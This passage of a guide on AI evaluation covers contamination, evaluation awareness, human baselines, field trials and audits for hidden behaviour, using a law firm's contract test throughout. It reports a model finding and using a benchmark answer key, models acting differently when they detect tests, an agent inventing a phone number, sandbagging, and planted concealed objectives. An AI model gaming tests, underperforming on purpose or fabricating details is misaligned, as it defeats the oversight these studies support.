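One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden marking program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range of notes, but the instructions don't mention these ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. It also stated what appeared to be hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. A good musician could guess standard vocal ranges, so a match doesn't prove that the model had already seen the hidden rules.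 Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in an earlier report. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

Makers can also inflate a score through selective reporting. Suppose a maker privately tests 20 versions of a model on 300 questions and publishes only the best result. If every version has a true accuracy of 90 per cent and their results vary independently, the best will score about 93 per cent on average. The real effect would usually be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. But a buyer who sees only the published score can't tell how many versions the maker tested.

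*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for inflation by comparing benchmarks. If scores on one test rise more after its release than scores on another test would predict, model makers may have started training for it. Simpler precautions are to ask the maker how many versions it tried and to ignore scores that nobody else has reproduced.

The law firm could make the same mistake. If it tries ten models on its 300 contracts and buys the winner, the winner's score will probably be a little too high, because luck helped it win. The firm should run the chosen model once on new contracts and use that result to decide whether the model is good enough.

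### Flaws that give marks for no work

A test can reward something other than the skill it is supposed to measure. The APEX-Agents benchmark, for example, used to give marks to models that listed several answers when only one was right.

Some benchmark flaws let the model find the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of the questions that it was probably being tested. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. This took research skill, but not the kind the score was meant to measure. In May, VentureBeat reported that DeepSWE's developers had also found Claude Opus exploiting a flaw in a benchmark.

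A correct answer that the model's recorded work doesn't explain suggests that the test has a flaw that inflates scores. Testers therefore need to read some successful runs as well as failures. When they find a flaw, they should fix it and rerun every model, because lowering only the score of the model where they found it would leave undiscovered cases in the other scores.

The firm's model has no tools, so it can't search for an answer key. But the contract files may reveal the answers if last year's lawyers highlighted the change-of-control clauses or left comments beside them. The firm should use copies without these marks, because new contracts won't have them.

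### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models:

1. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.
2. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether someone would use the output or only score it. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well with one could do little better than guessing with another.
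3. The share of answers that pointed to a test became the transcript's score.
4. They calculated the AUC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5.

The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Those models already have successors, which can probably recognise tests at least as well.

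The models may have distinguished test transcripts from real ones partly by subject matter. The test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while many of the real ones were coding sessions. The model that wrote a transcript also accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real use. Every model that judged the transcripts rated Claude's as more like real use.

A model's answer also depends on which question it is asked, especially for professional work. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the purpose of a GDPval task was to measure a model's performance. But when the researchers asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said they came from a test. Both answers are reasonable, because GDPval's tasks are realistic requests that are also part of a benchmark.

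Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour under test conditions minus its rate under conditions like real use. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points. The model's rate of misbehaviour in real use is then 25 per cent, so a claim that the rate stays below 10 per cent would be wrong even though the model passed the test.

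Anthropic examined Claude's internal calculations and found signs that it recognised it was being tested in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A tester who relies on such remarks will therefore probably miss many cases. But none of these figures shows that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

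The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a study of covert behaviour in AI models, run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Recognising a test therefore changes the results of at least some safety tests.

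Whether a model recognises a test probably matters much less for ordinary professional accuracy than for safety. A safety test often gives a model the chance to do something its training discourages, so a model that recognises the test may refrain when it otherwise wouldn't. A contract test calls for the same correct list as real work, and training rewards that list in both cases. But this is only an argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues say the effect on SWE-bench scores is undetermined, because nobody has compared those scores with the same models' performance on matching tasks under realistic conditions.

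A model can also behave differently in tests without recognising that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 24 percentage points in flattering or overly agreeable behaviour, depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. This is another reason for the firm to send test contracts in the same way as live ones. A difference between test and live behaviour could overturn a finding that the model stays within the firm's limit of 5 missed clauses in 100, but not a finding that it can spot an unusually worded clause, because one success is enough to prove that.

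### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test could also lower its score by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Li et al. and Vishwarupe et al. both list sandbagging as a threat, but neither team measures how often it happens.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is most serious in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring. If a model sandbagged in a law firm's test, the firm would at worst turn down a model that could have done the job. The maker has no obvious reason to train the model to fail, because it wants the sale.

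Possible signs that a model is underperforming deliberately are failures on easy tasks when it solves harder ones, a large improvement after a small change in the instruction, or a score well below chance. Ordinary faults can produce all of these, as Qwen3-14B's result on ArxivRoll probably shows. A tester should first look for format errors and cut-off answers, then try better prompts and more attempts. When the stakes are high, access to the model's internals may help to explain any signs that remain.

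### Secret tests that outsiders cannot check

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, the answer key and the marking. Liang and colleagues criticise permanently private benchmarks for this reason. The objection is serious because physicists could find the many faulty questions and answers in the physics benchmarks described earlier only by working through the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, publishes its rankings and a few sample questions but keeps the real ones private, so readers have to trust its makers about those.

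Publishing a test after using it, as ArxivRoll does, largely answers the objection. But someone has to write a new test each time, and a rise in scores may only mean that the new questions are easier. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam when people need especially trustworthy results, but accepts that open benchmarks remain useful for other purposes.

A neutral organisation can also hold the questions. In July 2026 NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme for testing models on data it keeps private. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), the agency will publish each model's scores with their uncertainty.

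AITE is still small. It started with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from only one model. NIST's *FAQs* mention language processing as a possible later theme, and warn that scores on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones. The programme can't yet help a law firm choose a model, although a professional body for lawyers might one day supply it with a set of contracts for testing.

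When a tester uses an API, even secret questions reach the model's maker, but a pilot in August 2026 avoided this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google and outside testers ran a model on confidential questions inside a protected computing environment, which kept the weights hidden from the testers and the questions hidden from Google. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old one. The pilot shows that the method is possible, but a law firm can't yet order such a test as a routine service.

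The firm can read every question in its own test, so the test's secrecy is less of a concern for its partners than for its clients. The firm could let a client's lawyer inspect a sample of contracts and marks under a confidentiality agreement.

### Two checks the firm can afford

The firm's answer key and most of its contracts have never been online, so contamination is less likely than with a public benchmark. But listed companies publish some of their important contracts, and standard templates circulate widely.

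The easier check is to compare the model's scores on contracts signed before and after its training data ends, a date makers usually disclose. Suppose the firm's clients signed 200 of the 300 contracts before that date and 100 after it, and the model got 180 of the older ones and 90 of the newer ones right. Both scores are 90 per cent, so there is no sign of inflation. But the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way, so the check can rule out only a large effect.

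The other check uses altered copies and takes a lawyer about two days. She picks 50 contracts at random from those that contain a change-of-control clause. If she picked only contracts that the model had got right, its random errors alone would make the copies look harder. She changes the names, dates and clause numbers in all 50 and deletes the change-of-control clauses from 25 of them. A colleague checks the copies, and the firm runs the model on both the copies and the originals.

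Suppose the model is right on the original but wrong on the copy in 10 cases, and the reverse happens once. If the changes made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, so the firm should distrust the original score and read the failures. The 25 copies with deletions are especially useful because, if the model still lists a clause that the lawyer has removed, its answer can't have come from the contract.

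## Comparing test scores with professionals and real use

The model overlooked a clause in 12 of the 200 contracts that contained one, or 6 per cent. The partners will want to know whether their own lawyers do any better, and whether lawyers who use the model miss fewer clauses or only finish sooner. The benchmark doesn't measure either, so the firm also needs evidence of how lawyers perform with and without the model.

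| Step | Cost to the firm | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline: lawyers do the same task without the model | Very little, because two lawyers have already read every contract | Whether 6 per cent is worse than the lawyers' own miss rate | What lawyers do with the model's answers |
| Trial: lawyers work with and without the model | About 100 hours of lawyers' time | The effect on time and on missed clauses | Rare harms, and changes in habits over months |
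| Records from use | An hour or two a week | Problems that nobody thought to test for | What would have happened without the model |

### The lawyers' own miss rate

A human baseline is the score of qualified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The firm can get one with little extra work because the two lawyers who prepared the answer key read each contract independently, so it can mark each lawyer's first list against the final key. Suppose one lawyer missed a clause in 8 of the 200 contracts (4 per cent) and the other in 14 (7 per cent). Their average of 5.5 per cent is close to the model's 6 per cent, and the second lawyer would fail the 5 per cent limit that the partners set for the model.

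This comparison slightly overstates the lawyers' performance, because the answer key leaves out any clause that both of them missed, unless the model found it. They also knew that a colleague would check their lists, and they had half an hour for each contract, which may be more than they get just before a deal closes. Any report of a baseline therefore has to state who did the work, how long they had and what help they could use.

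Whether the lawyers and the model miss the same clauses matters as much as how often each misses one. If their errors were independent, a given lawyer and the model would both miss a clause in about 0.3 per cent of contracts (0.055 × 0.06). If they all tend to miss clauses in definitions, the figure will be much higher. The firm can count the contracts where both missed a clause from lists it already has.

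### Twelve accountants and four tasks

Mercor has published a human baseline for accounting (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). The company hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. Barton calls them junior, although they had about five and a half years' experience on average. Each task involved searching a company's month-end files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table.

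The accountants scored about 37 per cent on average. Their results on individual tasks ranged from zero to about 90 per cent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but it was measured on only four tasks. Even 20 separate tasks completed without an error would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and 20 attempts at four tasks are weaker evidence. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a top score of 71.5 per cent on the full benchmark of 100 tasks.

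The tasks also suited the model. To make models fail, the task writers added realistic details that are easy to overlook and that build on one another, so a single missed number could ruin a score. The writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30 per cent and a mid-level one 55. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Barton accepts that the study left out much of the job, including talking to clients and working out what to ask them.

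Barton puts the cost of each marking criterion met at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for the accountants, a ratio of 49. But dividing by criteria *met* counts the accountants' lower accuracy a second time. The ratio would be roughly 18 per criterion attempted, and neither ratio includes the cost of having someone check the model's table.

Mercor sells training data, so it has an interest in the result. The post argues that benchmarks should move on to work that people can't do alone, and Mercor could build that kind of benchmark next. But the result also led Mercor to drop a planned study of how much AI helps accountants, because the models alone left no room for improvement. The study would have shown what accountants do with Claude's answers, which is what an accounting firm would most like to know.

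### Good answers that patients could not use

A medical experiment shows how much can go wrong at that point. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten everyday scenarios and agree on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or, as a control group, to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

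Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3 per cent of cases, compared with less than 44.2 per cent for people using them, who did no better than the control group.

The transcripts show that the three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69 per cent of conversations. This was about 26 percentage points below their test score, often because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

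At least another 34 points were lost after a correct suggestion had appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be correct, and people using a language model listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why they also did worse than people using a search engine, whose answers the researchers marked the same way.

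Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted the failure. For some conditions, the models scored above 80 per cent on exam questions, but fewer than 20 per cent of their users identified the condition. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A law firm shouldn't expect a model playing a lawyer to show how its own lawyers will behave.

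The experiment was published in February 2026, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions, but there seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with them. A similar trial in China finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Its results do not seem to have been published.

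The closest thing to a follow-up is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four made the model ask for more information before its final diagnosis, and they were about 28 per cent more accurate on average.

That fits what doctors know about interviewing patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. But Breda and colleagues measured whether the right condition was among the model's top five diagnoses, not whether the user understood or acted on it. Their study also had no comparison group without AI and relied on participants' own reports of what a clinician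 had diagnosed.

### When the user is an expert

Medical students and doctors get more out of a model than the public does. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, found that students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without one. Nobody without a model correctly diagnosed one of the cases, a rare blood vessel disease.

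In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how experts check an answer. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

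The sources were a mixed blessing. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor's reaction depended on whether the sources seemed to back CORA up:

| CORA wrong, doctor right at first | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source seemed to support CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the study had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may come from reconsidering. Still, the difference between 92 and 35 per cent is large. It should worry a law firm whose model quotes a clause for every entry, because the quoted words can be in the contract without amounting to a change-of-control clause.

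The doctors using CORA probably did no better than CORA alone. Of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources, CORA answered about 88 per cent correctly. Similarly, *RareLens* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were on average less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

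These studies show that adding a human check to a good model doesn't automatically make the result better. A hospital shouldn't conclude that it can remove the doctor, because the studies use written cases with all the facts in place. In practice, someone has to collect those facts and take responsibility for the decision.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on patients rather than written cases. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of these officers to work with an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant read the notes as an officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the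 officer could ignore.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The assistant may have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

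Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits did give higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had the assistant. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

One reason better notes didn't lead to healthier patients is that 98 per cent of patients had no treatment failure even without the assistant, so there was little room to improve. The researchers had planned the trial expecting the assistant to halve the failure rate, and they estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days may also have been too short to see a difference, and Penda already checked its clinicians' work more closely than many clinics do.

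Another reason is that officers often didn't take the advice. A panel of doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92 per cent of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5 per cent of cases, and the panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4 per cent. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), about an earlier study at Penda, had already described efforts to make the assistant step in at key moments without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

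GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out in June 2026, so the trial isn't conclusive about current models. But with a better model, most patients would still be healthy and the clinicians would still be busy.

### Invented citations in court

Legal research tools are an early example of products that fell short of what was promised. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to three commercial research tools and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42 per cent of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

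Those percentages are out of date because the products and their models have changed, but the definition is still useful. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than an invented one, and the dermatologists' reaction to apparently supportive sources suggests that a busy lawyer may not notice the problem.

Courts have recorded many filings with invented cases. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Such records show that the error happens and that lawyers sometimes fail to check, but not how often the error occurs.

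Calculating a rate requires the number of filings that lawyers have prepared with AI, which nobody counts. Five hundred known cases would be 1 per cent of 50,000 such filings but 0.01 per cent of 5 million. The 500 would also include only the fabrications that an opponent or a judge had noticed. If the number of known cases doubles in a year, models may have got worse, lawyers may be using them twice as much, or judges may have started checking for fabrications.

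Missed change-of-control clauses would leave an even poorer record than invented cases. An invented case appears in a public document that an opponent has every reason to attack, but a missed clause comes to light only if a lender or customer later relies on it, perhaps years after the purchase. The firm could miss a clause in one of every ten contracts and hear no complaints.

Small field studies need similar caution. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched the chatbot's conversations and never had to stop one on safety grounds. By the rule of three, no stops among 98 patients is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3 per cent. The doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it.

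### One long task in the real world

Trials and records need a product that people already use. For newer abilities, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an AI agent one or a few long, untidy tasks in a real setting and closely examining what it does. People may step in if something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent.

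They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a score can overstate how well a model does elsewhere. A score can also be too low because the agent failed on a technical obstacle that a person could have cleared in a minute, or because the tester couldn't afford to let it work for longer.

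For their own first test, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

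People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a pass mark would have hidden. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

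The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it, but that doesn't weaken a demonstration of what it can do.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. They add that such tests can't rank models and are hard to repeat, because the websites involved keep changing. They ask testers to record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost.

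The law firm could run the same kind of test on one finished purchase, starting from the folder as the seller sent it and ending with the report to the client. In the 300-contract test, someone had already matched each contract with its amendments, but in the seller's folder an amendment may be a file called "scan_0043" among the insurance papers. A lawyer who follows the whole run may find that clauses go missing before the model reads anything, though one purchase won't give the firm a failure rate.

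### Tasks, users or checking

Test scores and field results agree fairly well when people give the model the same complete, written case it would get in a test. The students and dermatologists both did better with the model's help. Test scores and field results diverge when someone has to describe the problem first, decide which suggestion to believe, or use better paperwork to get a better outcome.

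The choice of tasks explains some of Claude's lead over the accountants, since the tasks rewarded tireless attention to detail and didn't involve clients. It can't explain the gap in Bean and colleagues' experiment, where the models and the people had the same ten scenarios. Users in that experiment left out information, which lowered their scores considerably, and their difficulty in recognising a right answer probably lowered them more. Breda and colleagues' results suggest that a product can reduce these omissions by asking better questions.

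Professionals' main weakness seems to be checking the model's answers. They can usually give the model the whole file, so missing information is less of a problem, but the dermatologists gave up right answers for wrong ones and the Kenyan officers often disregarded sound advice. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and older models, so it is a reason for the law firm to test how well it checks answers rather than assume it will fail in the same way.

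The firm has a particular reason to do so, because under its claim a lawyer checks every clause on the model's list but doesn't reread the contract. Even a careful lawyer will miss a clause that isn't on the list.

### A two-week trial at the firm

The trial needs eight lawyers who did not help prepare the answer key, for up to two hours a day. The firm draws 160 contracts at random from the 300 for which it already has the correct answers. About 107 of the 160 should contain a clause.

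In the first week, four lawyers work alone and four work with the model. In the second week they swap, so that a fast or careful lawyer affects both conditions equally. Each lawyer handles 20 contracts a week. Over the two weeks, each contract gets one unaided review and one in which a different lawyer checks the model's list. The lawyers use the live product with its normal settings and record their time.

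The firm can also find out what would happen if a lawyer read every contract first and then looked at the model's list. This takes no extra reading. Someone merges each unaided list with the model's list for the same contract and times how long it takes to settle the differences. The results might be:

| | Lawyer alone | Lawyer checks the model's list | Lawyer reads first, then compares |
|---|---|---|---|
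| Contracts with a missed clause, out of 107 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Average time per contract | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 34 minutes |

In the middle column, the model left out a clause in six contracts, and in the seventh a lawyer mistakenly crossed out a real one. The difference between six and seven is so small that another two weeks could easily reverse it, but the difference in time is far too large to be due to chance. On a purchase with 200 contracts, checking the model's lists instead of reading the contracts would save about 70 hours.

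It would also leave about nine contracts per purchase with an overlooked clause, compared with seven or eight for a lawyer alone and about one for the two together. The partners might accept checked lists for minor supply contracts and pay for both readings of every loan agreement. They still couldn't tell a client that the model misses a clause in fewer than 5 of every 100 contracts that contain one.

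Based on the earlier test, about ten of the model's lists should include a false entry accompanied by a genuine quotation from the contract. The partners should count how many of these entries the lawyers crossed out. If the lawyers left most of them in, they were approving the lists without checking them, and the figure of nine minutes per contract overstates the benefit of using the model.

The right-hand column is a best case because those lawyers read each contract as if nobody else would. They may skim once they know a model is reading it too, and the two-week trial is too short for anyone to grow careless. So after the trial, a lawyer who hasn't seen the model's list should read three randomly chosen live contracts in full each week. That takes about 75 hours a year and covers roughly 100 contracts that contain a clause, which is enough to show whether the miss rate has risen from 6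 per cent to 15.

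## When answers alone are not enough

The law firm has learned, without looking inside the model, that the model overlooks a clause in about 6 per cent of the contracts that contain one. The weekly readings will show whether that rate gets much worse. Access to the weights would hardly make this estimate more accurate, because the firm needs only the contracts, the model's answers and lawyers to count the errors.

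But suppose a partner asks whether someone could have trained the model to overlook clauses in one particular bank's loan agreements. If that bank wrote six of last year's 6,000 contracts, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of them is in the test of 300. If one is, and the model misses a clause in it, testers cannot tell from the answer whether the model was trained to miss it or made an ordinary error.

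If the partner names the bank, the firm can still test this by having a lawyer put the bank's name on copies of 50 other loan agreements and check whether the model misses more clauses than in the originals. The model's answers alone are not enough when nobody knows which bank to try, or whether a bank's name is the trigger.

### Questions that justify asking for more

Hidden behaviour of this kind is one good reason to ask for more than black-box access, and rare but grave failures are another. A hospital might have to try hundreds of thousands of random prescriptions to find the one that makes a model approve a fatal dose, whereas a tester with the weights can search for it. Testers also need deeper access to find the causes of a model's behaviour, since experiments such as adding headings to clauses can only partly explain it. A buyer who wants to know what the model was trained on needs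 to see the maker's documents.

For most other questions, extra access adds cost and risk but little evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, but does not settle when an auditor needs more. These four cases are a reasonable answer to that question.

### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers have to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. With the weights, testers can search more systematically. They can calculate the gradient for any input, which shows what small change would do most to push the model towards a particular wrong answer, then make that change and repeat the process. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds.

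Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this kind of search. The attackers ran it on open-weight models and found that the resulting inputs also worked on the closed ones. This shows how useful weights are, and that testers who lack a model's weights can sometimes use another model's instead.

Internal evidence could also help to show that a model does *not* do something. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With the internal values, she can train a classifier to tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the model probably isn't using the information. (The classifier might just be a poor one, so this is stronger evidence but not proof.)

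Fine-tuning lets a tester bring out abilities that the maker has suppressed but not removed. Testers can also learn things from documents that they would not learn by questioning the model or inspecting its weights. Researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets because they could examine the data.

In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Their own case for deeper access, from January 2024, rests mainly on what individual techniques can do. Since then, researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and compared how well different tools find them.

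### Searching for a planted behaviour

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the process that rewarded it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few for a fair comparison of tools, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the search on the same model.

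Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours included always flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

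| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal values towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

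The honesty tool was the worst of the white-box tools, and none of them matched the best black-box tools. On the models easiest to investigate, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't know how to use the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

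The success of the three black-box tools counts less against Casper and colleagues than it seems to. The tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Many commercial APIs accept only a normal conversation, so their customers can't use these tools. A law firm with such an API is in the first row of the table, with a success rate of about a third.

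Every model in the experiment also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that had none. The researchers planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) suggests that the usefulness of white-box tools depends on the fault being looked for. The study trained small models to change their answers to medical questions according to the patient's race, sex or age. One version chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator then looked for the bias in 163 models, with and without three white-box tools. All three helped it find racial bias, but the honesty tool made it worse at finding age bias. Black-box questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.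 A hospital can read that reasoning without special access if the service displays it, but it can't count on a biased model to mention the bias.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether investigators could recognise sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

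The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, varying the prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal values. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. They wrongly judged all three normal models to be sandbagging and missed one of the two that were.

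The investigators failed mainly because they relied on the models' answers. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly, and the non-sandbagging models behaved oddly. Probes were more promising and picked up signs of deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the odd behavior of the non-sandbagging models also triggered the probes, and the investigators couldn't tell which detections to trust.

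In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

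A tester who wants to know what a model *can* do can train it briefly on the task and measure it again, without having to prove that it was underperforming on purpose. This is the strongest practical argument here for access beyond questions and answers, and it may not require handing over the weights, since some makers offer fine-tuning through an API. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms without having been trained to. Their study also had only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round.

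### How far interpretability has come

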